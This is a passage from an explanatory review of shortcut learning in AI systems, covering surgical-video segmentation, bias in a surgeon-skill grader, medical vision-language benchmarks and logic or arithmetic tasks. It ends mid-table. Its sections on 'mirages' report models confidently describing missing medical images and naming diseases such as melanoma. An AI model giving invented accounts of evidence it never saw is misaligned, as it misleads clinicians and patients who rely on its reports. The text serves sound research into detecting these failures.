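The researchers therefore looked for pairs of video frames in which the instruments had moved a lot but the background had barely changed. They marked the instruments in every frame of 23 short clips from the test operations, then took the 50 pairs from each clip that best met both criteria. If the system relies only on anatomy, it should mark almost the same zones in both frames of a pair.

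To measure the agreement they used the Dice score. If $A$ is the set of pixels marked as safe in one frame and $B$ the set in the other, then

$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

Two safe zones of 1,000 and 1,200 pixels that share 880 pixels have a score of (2 × 880)/(1,000 + 1,200) = 0.8. The researchers averaged the scores for the safe zone, the dangerous zone and the background.

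The system's average score was 0.87, and its scores for individual clips ranged from 0.67 to 0.97. In two example pairs from the paper, the safe zone was larger where the instrument was present. Some of the shortfall from 1 may not be a fault, since a moving instrument hides different tissue and the background is never completely still. Comparing systems on the same pairs is more informative, because they all face the same difficulty.

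### Pasting instruments into the training images

To break the link between instruments and the safe zone, Protserov and colleagues cut 215 pictures of instruments out of the training videos and pasted them into the training images at random positions and angles. They left the zone labels unchanged. An instrument was then about as likely to appear over dangerous tissue as over safe tissue.

Pasting also covers part of the image, which can improve a network for unrelated reasons, so the researchers pasted black instrument-shaped patches as a control. They also tried two general remedies for shortcuts: DFR, which retrains the last layer of the network on less biased data, and MARG-CTRL, which changes the error that training minimises.

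| Training method | Lowest clip score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.668 | 0.873 |
| Two black shapes | 0.652 | 0.879 |
| One pasted instrument | 0.698 | 0.893 |
| Two pasted instruments | 0.765 | 0.908 |
| Three pasted instruments | 0.780 | 0.897 |
| DFR | 0.667 | 0.872 |
| MARG-CTRL | 0.714 | 0.897 |

Pasting in two instruments gave the best average, and the black shapes made almost no difference. The gain therefore seems to come from the appearance of real instruments rather than from hiding part of the picture. On two more videos, in which a second network tracked the instruments, the improvement grew with the distance the instruments had moved.

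The remedy did not work on every clip. Protserov and colleagues report in one place that 19 of the 23 clips improved, which leaves four that did not, but elsewhere they put that number at six. They examined the failures by hand and found no clear cause.

A system that marked every pixel as background would be perfectly consistent, so accuracy matters too. The researchers found that the retrained system still matched the human labels about as well as before on ordinary test images, where the instruments are nearly always in the usual place. This rules out a general loss of accuracy but does not show that the system is right when an instrument strays into the dangerous zone.

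To test the effect of light, the researchers added an artificial bright spot to each test image in 50 different ways and compared the system's output before and after. The output changed most when the spot fell inside the zone that the system had marked as safe, which is where a surgeon would normally point the light. On average, the system changed 5% of the pixels it had first marked as dangerous to safe, and another 5% to background. Even a small percentage could matter if the pixels cover a structure that the surgeon must not cut, though a thin strip along the edge of the zone may be harmless.

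Training with random bright spots reduced the two figures to 1.5% and 3.3%. The training spots had the same shape as the test spots, so the benefit under real lighting changes could be smaller.

Surgeons in training are probably most at risk, because their instruments and lights are more often in the wrong place. If a trainee moved an instrument towards dangerous tissue, the safe zone might move with it. Protserov and colleagues expect this from how the shortcut works, but they could not measure it because they had no videos from less experienced surgeons.

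### Underskilling and overskilling

A skill-grading system can also make more mistakes about some surgeons than about others. Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023), in *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, looked for such differences in SAIS, a system that several of them had helped develop. They were considering uses such as training medical students and deciding which surgeons may operate on patients.

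The videos show surgeons stitching the bladder to the urethra during robotic removal of the prostate. SAIS takes clips of 5 to 30 seconds and rates two skills, needle handling and needle driving, as low or high. The handling rating depends on how often the surgeon has to adjust the grip on the needle, and the driving rating depends on how smoothly the needle passes through the tissue. The researchers trained SAIS on 78 videos from the University of Southern California (USC). They tested it there and at two other hospitals, St. Antonius in Germany and Houston Methodist in Texas.

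Underskilling means rating good work as low skill, and overskilling means rating poor work as high skill. Kiyasseh and colleagues measure them with the two predictive values, treating "low" as the negative answer:

$$\text{NPV}=P(\text{truly low}\mid\text{rated low}),\qquad \text{PPV}=P(\text{truly high}\mid\text{rated high}).$$

An NPV of 0.71 means that 29 of every 100 low ratings were undeserved. SAIS has an underskilling bias if its NPV differs between groups of surgeons, and an overskilling bias if its PPV does. The researchers defined an expert as a surgeon with more than 100 robotic operations. They also compared operations on prostates smaller and larger than 49 ml.

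| Skill and hospital | Groups compared | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Needle handling, USC | novices / experts | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Needle driving, USC | novices / experts | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| Needle driving, Houston | novices / experts | 0.57 / 0.80 |
| Needle handling, USC | smaller / larger prostates | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Needle handling, St. Antonius | smaller / larger prostates | 0.80 / 0.93 |
| Needle handling, Houston | smaller / larger prostates | 0.73 / 0.88 |

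Whether the bias was against novices or experts depended on the task and the hospital. At USC, low ratings were less reliable for novices in needle handling but less reliable for experts in needle driving. In Houston, low ratings for needle driving were much less reliable for novices. The results of an audit of one skill at one hospital could easily have been misleading about which group was at a disadvantage.

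These gaps need careful reading, because NPV depends on how common low-skill work is in each group. Kiyasseh and colleagues report that 65% of the novices' ratings and 45% of the experts' ratings in their data were low. Suppose a system is right about 75% of clips, whoever the surgeon is and whatever the true skill. Its NPV would be

$$\frac{0.65\times0.75}{0.65\times0.75+0.35\times0.25}\approx0.85$$

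for novices and, by the same calculation, 0.71 for experts. This is close to the gap for needle driving at USC, even though the imagined system makes errors at the same rate for everyone. The shares in the actual test sets would be somewhat different, because the researchers balanced low-skill and high-skill clips overall. The calculation can't explain the gap in needle handling at USC, where novices had the lower NPV.

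The samples were also small. According to the supplement by Kiyasseh and colleagues, the novice group in Houston was a single surgeon, so the low NPV of 0.57 may reflect that person's style rather than inexperience. At USC, each test of needle handling had one to five novices. The researchers kept each video in either the training set or the test set, but the same surgeon could appear in both. In one of the ten splits, the training set included all 19 surgeons. Recognising a surgeon could therefore help SAIS at USC, though less than it would help a model in JIGSAWS, because SAIS has a label for each clip rather than for each surgeon.

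### Was experience the shortcut?

SAIS might have learned to rate surgeons by the effortless manner of an experienced surgeon instead of by the actual criteria. Kiyasseh and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they predicted the true rating from both SAIS's score and the surgeon's experience. The score was still informative after controlling for experience, with an odds ratio of 2.27. It therefore reflects more than experience, but a system that used both skill and experience would give a similar result.

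The researchers then retrained SAIS on data with equal numbers of clips from novices and experts at each skill level, so that experience no longer predicted the label. The underskilling bias was unchanged. The experiment therefore did not show that reliance on experience caused the bias, and the cause remains unknown.

### A remedy for one error that worsens the other

Kiyasseh and colleagues suspected that SAIS was relying on irrelevant parts of the clips, so they tried TWIX (training with explanations), in which human raters mark the seconds of each low-skill clip that justify the low rating. A small network learns to predict these marks from the same features that SAIS uses for its rating, and the two train together. This encourages SAIS to encode the moments that matter to a human rater.

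The researchers judged success by the NPV of the worst-off group rather than by the gap between groups, because the gap would also shrink if the system became worse for everyone else. At USC, TWIX raised the worst-off group's NPV in needle driving by up to 32%, and the AUC for all surgeons rose from 0.821 to 0.843. The effect varied between hospitals. For the groups defined by prostate size, the gain in needle driving was 19% at USC but only 1% at St. Antonius, and some results in Houston got worse.

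They also tested two common remedies on needle handling at USC. One was to add training data by putting medium-skill clips into the low-skill category. The other was to train the image network first on about eight million unlabelled images from all three hospitals.

| Remedy | Underskilling bias | Overskilling bias |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | down 3.7% | up 6.7% |
| Training on unlabelled images | down 7.7% | up 7.0% |
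| TWIX | down 3.0% | down 4.0% |

TWIX had the smallest effect on underskilling but was the only remedy that also reduced overskilling. A developer who measured only underskilling would have chosen the unlabelled images and made overskilling worse. Similarly, when a developer makes a system less likely to give low ratings, the low ratings that remain are more often deserved, but more poor work passes as good.

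The success of TWIX does not prove that SAIS had been using irrelevant frames, since the marks gave the system extra information from human experts, which could have helped anyway. A companion paper, *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, supports the idea that SAIS's focus was part of the problem. The frames that SAIS treated as important matched the human marks better for some groups of surgeons than for others, and TWIX improved the match.

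The researchers also tested SAIS on medical students who practised on a gel model. It underskilled the male students, and TWIX reduced this bias as well.

### When the raters are biased

All of these measurements use human ratings as the ground truth. Kiyasseh and colleagues had their raters practise on the same clips until they agreed more than 80% of the time, and hid each surgeon's level of experience from them. But when raters disagreed, the lowest rating became the label. This rule biases the labels towards low skill, especially for surgeons whose raters disagreed most often.

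One experienced gynaecologist rated the performances in JIGSAWS without knowing whose they were, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted phase recognition and skill assessment in laparoscopic surgery*. With no second rater to compare against, researchers can't tell how much a rating depends on the person who gave it.

Like biased diagnoses, biased ratings can make a fair system look unfair. Suppose a test set has 100 clips by women and 100 by men, and half of each group deserves a high rating. The raters' only errors are to mark a fifth of the women's good clips as low. A system that judges every clip correctly gives 50 high ratings to women, but ten of these count as errors because they disagree with the raters. Its PPV is therefore 80% for women and 100% for men, so it appears to overskill women, while a system that copied the raters' prejudice would get a perfect score.

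Narayanan, Sasi Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Effect of Implicit Bias on Performance of Unbiased Deep Learning*, simulated biased ratings of cataract surgery videos. They trained systems on an expert surgeon's ratings, which they treated as unbiased, then altered the ratings in the test set in steps of 10% to favour women or men. On 99 videos from one institution, the AUC started at 0.80. Each step lowered it by an average of 2.5% when the ratings favoured women and 9.49% when they favoured men, although the systems had not changed.

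On 97 videos from a public dataset, the losses were 1.89% and 0.81%, and the larger loss was now for ratings that favoured women. Even without the added bias, the system was barely better than chance on those videos, with an AUC of 0.62 (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.74). The direction and size of the effect therefore probably depend on the videos. Because the researchers introduced the bias themselves, the figures do not measure how biased real raters are.

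## Correct answers given without the image

An X-ray classifier takes only an image as input. A vision-language model also takes a question, so a doctor can upload an X-ray, ask whether there is fluid around the left lung, and get an answer in words. This creates another opportunity for shortcuts, because the model can infer the answer from the wording of the question.

### The partial-input test

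A partial-input test measures how well a model can predict a label without the evidence that should decide it. The test became well known through research on natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. To build one large dataset, SNLI, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write a sentence of each kind.

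Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always giving the most common answer would have scored 34%. The right label was often predictable from the workers' wording. Many made a sentence false by adding a word such as "nobody", or made it safely true by replacing "dog" with "animal". Even "cat" was a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many captions were about dogs.

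Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading systems that read both sentences. The best scored 93% on the examples that the simple classifier got right and 73% on the others. Deleting the easy examples would not necessarily fix the dataset. If researchers removed every false sentence containing "no", the word would appear only in the other two classes and become a new clue.

### Medical questions with the images removed

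In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to four general models that were then among the strongest: GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, once with the images and once without. The instructions stayed the same, so a model might be told to base its answer on a radiology image it had not received.

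Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was generally highest on medical ones.

Some of that retained accuracy is luck. The radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 80% by reading the images and guessed at random without them would still keep 50/80, or 63%, of its accuracy. In Asadi and colleagues' own results on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them. The images therefore added slightly more than the model scored from text alone, contrary to the paper's statement that text alone contributed more for every model.

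In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Random guessing would score 20%, so luck can't fully explain the second result. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is the right thing to do.

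Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they had replaced all four, GPT-5's score fell to 20% without images but rose to 90.9% with them. Much of its earlier success without images therefore depended on the original set of options. The model may have memorised some of the published questions, or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together and which of them is usually correct.

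### Findings in images that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" for an answer that describes a missing image as if it were there. To measure how often this happens, they wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without the images. Every model they tested described visual details without mentioning a problem more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that did not exist, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

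The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose a missing skin photograph, heart tracing, brain scan, chest X-ray or pathology slide, 200 times for each type. The model often answered "normal", but it more often named a disease, and its answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the results do not show how often a model would invent a disease in ordinary use. The test does resemble a failed upload in which the software still lists the attachment and nobody notices that the image is missing.

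Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they asked the same questions without mentioning that the image was missing. They suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image is present, but they did not examine its internal workings, and a model that has been told to guess may simply answer more cautiously. Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess. Because accuracy falls under that instruction, this method will miss some of them.

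### A text-only model that beat radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues took a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed much larger models that were given the X-rays, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The base model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

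The way *ReXVQA* was made helps explain this. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without seeing the X-rays (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025). More than a third of the questions are about which findings are absent. Reports tend to list the same absences, so a model could plausibly learn which option is usually right. Radiologists checked 200 questions against the X-rays and found only one mismatch, but a question that matches its X-ray can still be answerable without it.

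The comparison with radiologists is limited because the human readers were three residents, doctors still training in radiology, and because they had no chance to learn the question writer's habits, whereas the model had been trained on 100,000 examples. The residents answered 200 questions and scored 66%, 70% and 77%. To measure what the X-rays contribute, researchers would need to train a comparable model on the same questions with the X-rays included.

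Pal and colleagues had earlier reported that MedGemma, a medical model that is given the X-rays, scored 84% on the residents' questions. They called this the first time that AI had consistently exceeded experts at reading chest X-rays. The text-only model undermines that claim by beating these residents on this benchmark without reading an X-ray, though its result does not show how MedGemma got its answers.

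### Removing the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete each question that at least one model got right, and compare the models, with images, on the rest. An optional step trains a text-only model to find further questions to delete. The researchers tried the method without this step on three benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscope images), MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro (university subjects).

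| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
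| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

B-Clean deleted 74% to 77% of the questions in each benchmark, but many of these may have been perfectly good. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%,$$

so the method would delete about half of a flawless benchmark.

The lower scores are also hard to interpret. B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image, so it tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer and questions with a mistake in the answer key. That may be why GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the new scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning. Even among those models, small differences could be due to chance.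 GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped ranks on two benchmarks, but the new gaps were only two percentage points on 514 questions and one point on 428.

### A faulty benchmark or a model that ignores images

If a model can answer a question without the image, the question is a poor test of whether the model can read images, but the model may still use the image when it has one. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without images and 90 with them. The first uses the image only when the wording leaves the answer open, while the second always uses the image, which usually supports the answer the wording suggests. Their scores are the same, so a partial-input test can't distinguish them. If researchers replaced every image with one that called for a different answer, the first model would keep its old answer on at least 70 questions, while the second would change most of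 its answers.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran this kind of test on language inference. They chose examples that a simple classifier or a model without the first sentence could label correctly. In one example, the first sentence described a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the second falsely said she was riding it in a desert. They rewrote the first sentence so that she rode through the Sahara, which made the second sentence true. A model that relied only on the second sentence would now be wrong. A model trained on both sentences gave the right new answer at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% of the time for the other. A broader study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models still rely on part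 of the input, depending on the task and the data.

To show that a medical model ignores its images, researchers need to replace an image with one that changes the right answer. They also need a control swap that leaves the right answer unchanged, because some models change their answers erratically. And they need to know how well the model reads the new images, since a model that misreads an image may keep its old answer by mistake.

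### Swapping the X-ray

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked systems yes-or-no questions about whether an X-ray showed a given finding. For each question that a system got right, they made both kinds of swap, substituting another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite, and one for which it was the same. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed.

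| System | Opposite answer | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 59.5% | 17.7% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the finding had changed, so there is little sign that it used the X-ray to check for the finding. The first three models' answers changed much more often when the finding changed, which shows that they did use the image.

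Those three still kept about half of their answers when the right answer had reversed. Much of this persistence may come from misreading the new X-ray rather than ignoring it, because the image-only classifier in the last row, which receives no question text, also kept 40% of its answers.

The same study shows that the mix of questions can inflate a system's score. A model that received only the text scored 91.8% on a set of questions where every finding was present, because it nearly always said yes. On questions that needed the image, the best vision-language model beat it by about ten percentage points when sensitivity and specificity were weighted equally. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two qualified radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

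Gu and colleagues also swapped the images in 40 questions so that one of the wrong options became correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% on the original questions and 51.7% on the altered ones, which they take as evidence of brittle shortcuts. However, a model that ignored the images would have scored far lower, because its previously correct answers would now be wrong. They acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) uses a finer test, which erases a single lesion and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

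Swapping an image is weaker evidence of whether a model uses it if the correct answer might stay the same. Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced images with similar ones that had a different recorded answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. But the recorded answer appears to belong to the replacement image's own question, so the correct answer to the original question may not have changed.

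Zafar and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for changing its answer after such a swap. Its accuracy on 400 medical questions rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. But its accuracy without the image rose more, from 34.5% to 50.8%, and it became more likely to keep its answer when the researchers scrambled the image. The training made the model more accurate without clearly making it more dependent on the image.

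### When the model also has a report

A model may use the image in one setting and largely ignore it in another. *Modalens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) put 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays to MedGemma-27B, then swapped in a different X-ray, usually of the same patient. The swap changed 20.9% of the model's answers when it was not given the radiologist's report, but only 4.3% when the original report accompanied both X-rays.

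Many of the unchanged answers were right, because most swaps did not affect the finding in question. But in a version of the test with slightly different instructions, the model was no more likely to change its answer when the finding had changed (4.3%) than when it had not (4.8%). Relying on an accurate report is reasonable, but a report may be wrong or describe an earlier scan. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made almost no difference.

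*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that swapping the image lowered MedGemma's accuracy only from 76% to 72%. Text that conflicted with the image lowered the accuracy of every model tested to between 17% and 34%, below chance.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

A swap shows whether the answer depends on the image, but not what happens inside the model. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect mirages when the image is present. Probes are small models that predict a property from another model's internal activations. The researchers labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They compared these with answers to questions where the model, without the image, responded that it could not see one.

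On radiology questions, the basic probes distinguished the two groups 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that read only the text of the answers scored about 60%. Another kind of probe, which compared activations with and without the image, scored 96% to 97%, but this is weaker evidence than the figure suggests because the model's response without the image also helped determine the label.

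Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the wording alone, and in the other it forms something like a false image internally. Cleaning up the questions would help only with the first. They present this distinction as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational. Their labels have the same weakness as the partial-input test, since a model that reads the image correctly may give the same answer it would have guessed. Altering the activations and seeing whether the answers change would provide stronger evidence. *CRAFT* (2026) takes this approach and reports finding small parts of medical models that cause misleading text to override the image.

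## Statistical patterns in place of reasoning in logic and mathematics

Networks can score well on logic problems without reasoning, because logic itself makes some answers predictable from superficial features of the problem. This can happen even when a program generates millions of problems, labels every one correctly and includes in each everything needed to solve it. Such problems lack the traces that hospitals, scanners and human raters leave in medical data.

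### A logic task with a known solution

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces a family of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem has facts ("Alice is kind"), rules ("if kind and tall, then happy") and a question ("Is Alice happy?"). The answer is yes if the facts and rules prove that she is, and no otherwise. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. The reasoning takes at most six steps. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, so knowing English doesn't help.

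A procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It starts with the facts, applies each rule whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

The researchers first asked whether BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, could carry out this procedure at all. They proved that a BERT with $n$ layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most $n-2$ steps. The proof gives the weights explicitly. The first layer converts the text into a list of rules, and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. The attention mechanism, which passes information between parts of the text, identifies which of each rule's conditions are already proved. If all of them are, a small calculation marks the rule's conclusion as proved. The researchers built this network with the standard 12 layers, and it solved every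 problem of up to ten steps.

They then trained an ordinary BERT on examples, which they generated in two ways:

- Rule-priority sampling draws the facts and rules at random and then works out the answer.
- Label-priority sampling first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice and then draws facts and rules that fit.

Both methods can produce every problem in the family. Each dataset had 560,000 examples, divided equally between problems of zero to six steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

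| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Forward chaining would solve every test problem. The trained networks came close on new problems from the same source as their training data, but the first network did little better than random guessing on the hardest problems from the other source. Size can't explain this failure, because a network of the same size can represent the correct procedure.

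Training on both kinds of problem did not fix the failure. The new network scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture. Its score on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues adjusted label-priority sampling slightly so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs.

### Why more rules make "yes" more likely

A small example shows one clue that a network could use. Suppose there are three adjectives (kind, tall and happy), Alice is kind, and the question is whether she is happy. If every rule has a single condition, there are six possible rules. The answer is yes if the problem includes "if kind, then happy", or if it includes both "if kind, then tall" and "if tall, then happy". Counting every possible set of rules gives:

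| Number of rules | Possible sets | Sets where the answer is yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, a strategy that ignores the content of the rules and answers yes whenever there are three or more is right about 83% of the time. Always answering yes would be right 68% of the time.

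The same thing happens in the real data, where the answer is yes for 49.9% of rule-priority problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This is because the logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a rule can create a new proof but never invalidate an old one. The link between the number of rules and the answer therefore appears whenever someone chooses rules without regard to the answer. Its strength depends on the sampling method, so a network that relies on it does worse on the other dataset.

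To test whether BERT used this clue, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-priority data, in which yes and no answers were equally common for every number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems, the original network scored 95.5% on the ordinary data and 88.3% on the balanced data. The researchers write that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop. That is a little too strong, because the balanced problems also seem to be somewhat harder. A network trained on the balanced data scored lower on it (94.4%) than on the ordinary data (97.0%), though its drop was much smaller. Balanced training also raised the score on six-step label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, but the network was still far from the correct procedure.

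### The cost of removing the clues

Balancing the data means throwing problems away. If a share $p$ of the problems with some feature have the answer yes, and $p$ is above one half, a developer can keep only $2(1-p)$ of them. To end up with as many problems as before, the developer has to generate

$$\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. The number of rules is only one clue among many. More facts also make a yes more likely, while longer rules make it less likely, because more conditions have to hold. These clues are stronger in combination:

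| Problems with | Share with answer yes | Problems to generate, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average rule length near 2.7 | 97.5% | 20 |
| 15 facts, the same rule length and 58 rules | 99.1% | 56 |

Balancing the number of rules up to 80 required 5.6 million problems, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that going up to 110 would take 56 million. In the small example, no amount of data could balance the number of rules, because every problem with five rules has the answer yes. Since the full text of a problem determines its answer, nobody could balance the data for every possible feature of the text.

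Developers can therefore remove the clues they have thought of, but a model may learn others during training. A high score on problems from one source is poor evidence that a model has learned forward chaining, though this doesn't prove that training can never produce it. The experiments on simplicity bias also showed that training may not settle on a correct rule even when one exists.

### Integrals that fail when a coefficient changes

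Two earlier systems for narrow mathematical tasks show other ways a good score can mislead. In 2019, Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a network to find integrals. Anyone can check an integral by differentiating it, which should give back the original function. On the public test sets, at least one of the network's ten best candidates was correct for 95.6% to 99.6% of problems.

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the same network on simple variations. The network correctly integrated $26x^{42}$ as $\frac{26}{43}x^{43}$, but for $88x^{42}$ it gave $8x^{43}$. Its first answer was wrong for 45.5% of functions of this form, although the training data covered that range of coefficients well. It made no mistakes on functions such as $26x$, where the rule is to divide the coefficient by 2, so it had learned that case but not the general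 rule.

The network also failed to combine problems it could already solve. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. The network integrated $x^{209}$ and $x^{764}$ correctly, but gave $\frac{1}{205}x^{205}$ as the integral of their sum. It got 84.9% of such sums of two powers wrong. For sums of problems from the original validation set, all of which it had solved separately, it failed on 15.0% of pairs and 79.2% of groups of four.

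Some of the errors suggest a strange internal method. For example, the integral of the constant −33 is $-33x$, but the network gave $x^2 + x - (x+16)^2$, which simplifies to $-31x - 256$. A search program found this case by looking specifically for failures, so the case does not show how common such errors are.

Checking more candidate answers helped with some problems. For functions of the form $k_1e^{k_2x}$, the failure rate fell from about 30% with one candidate to 3% with 500. But for sums of two powers, 70.8% of problems remained unsolved even with 50 candidates.

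### A wrong rule for common divisors, written out in full

In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) wrote down the rule that small networks had learned in training. With most networks, researchers can only infer the rule. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 30 and 45 is 15. Charton trained the networks on pairs of numbers up to one million, written as strings of digits.

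With ordinary base-10 digits, the network was right for 84.7% of random pairs, but it could produce only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100. It had in effect learned a list $D$ of the products of one number from {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} and one from {1, 5, 25}. For almost every pair, it gave the largest number in $D$ that divided both numbers, so it answered 5 for 30 and 45, and 1 for 7 and 14.

These are divisors that the last digits of a number reveal, just as a final 0 or 5 reveals divisibility by 5. The high score follows from how common small GCDs are. For two random numbers, the probability that the GCD is $k$ is $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, so 61% of pairs have a GCD of 1. Adding up the probabilities for the network's list gives

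$$\sum_{k\in D}\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}\approx 84.3\%,$$

which is very close to the measured accuracy.

The base in which the numbers were written had a large effect on the networks, although it does not change the GCD. In base 30, where the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, a network produced 27 of the 100 GCDs and scored 94.7%. In base 31 it produced two and scored 61.3%. Checking the last digits is sound mathematics, unlike counting the rules in a logic problem, so the network's method is an incomplete version of the right one and not a shortcut in the strict sense.

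Better training data helped a great deal. When Charton included many more small numbers, the base-10 network learned 48 of the GCDs and scored 97.6% on random pairs. Making large GCDs more common as well raised that total to 65, and networks using some larger bases learned 91. But the base-10 network's accuracy on random pairs fell to 94.3%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have chosen the network that had learned fewer GCDs.

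### Word problems with new names, numbers and sentences

These networks were small and gave their answers without writing out intermediate steps. In 2026, AI systems proved major open problems in mathematics, so the failures of small or older models are weak evidence of what machine learning can achieve. To study the separate question of what a high score shows about a particular model, researchers often alter problems that the model can already solve.

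Much of this work uses GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 of them into templates and filled in new names and numbers. In another version, the researchers added a clause that seemed relevant but was not meant to affect the answer. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), one such clause could cut accuracy by up to 65%.

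More recent tests show large differences between models. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed the characters' names in 341 GSM8K problems and the number format in 336 others, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and counted how often a right answer became wrong.

| Model | New names | New number format |
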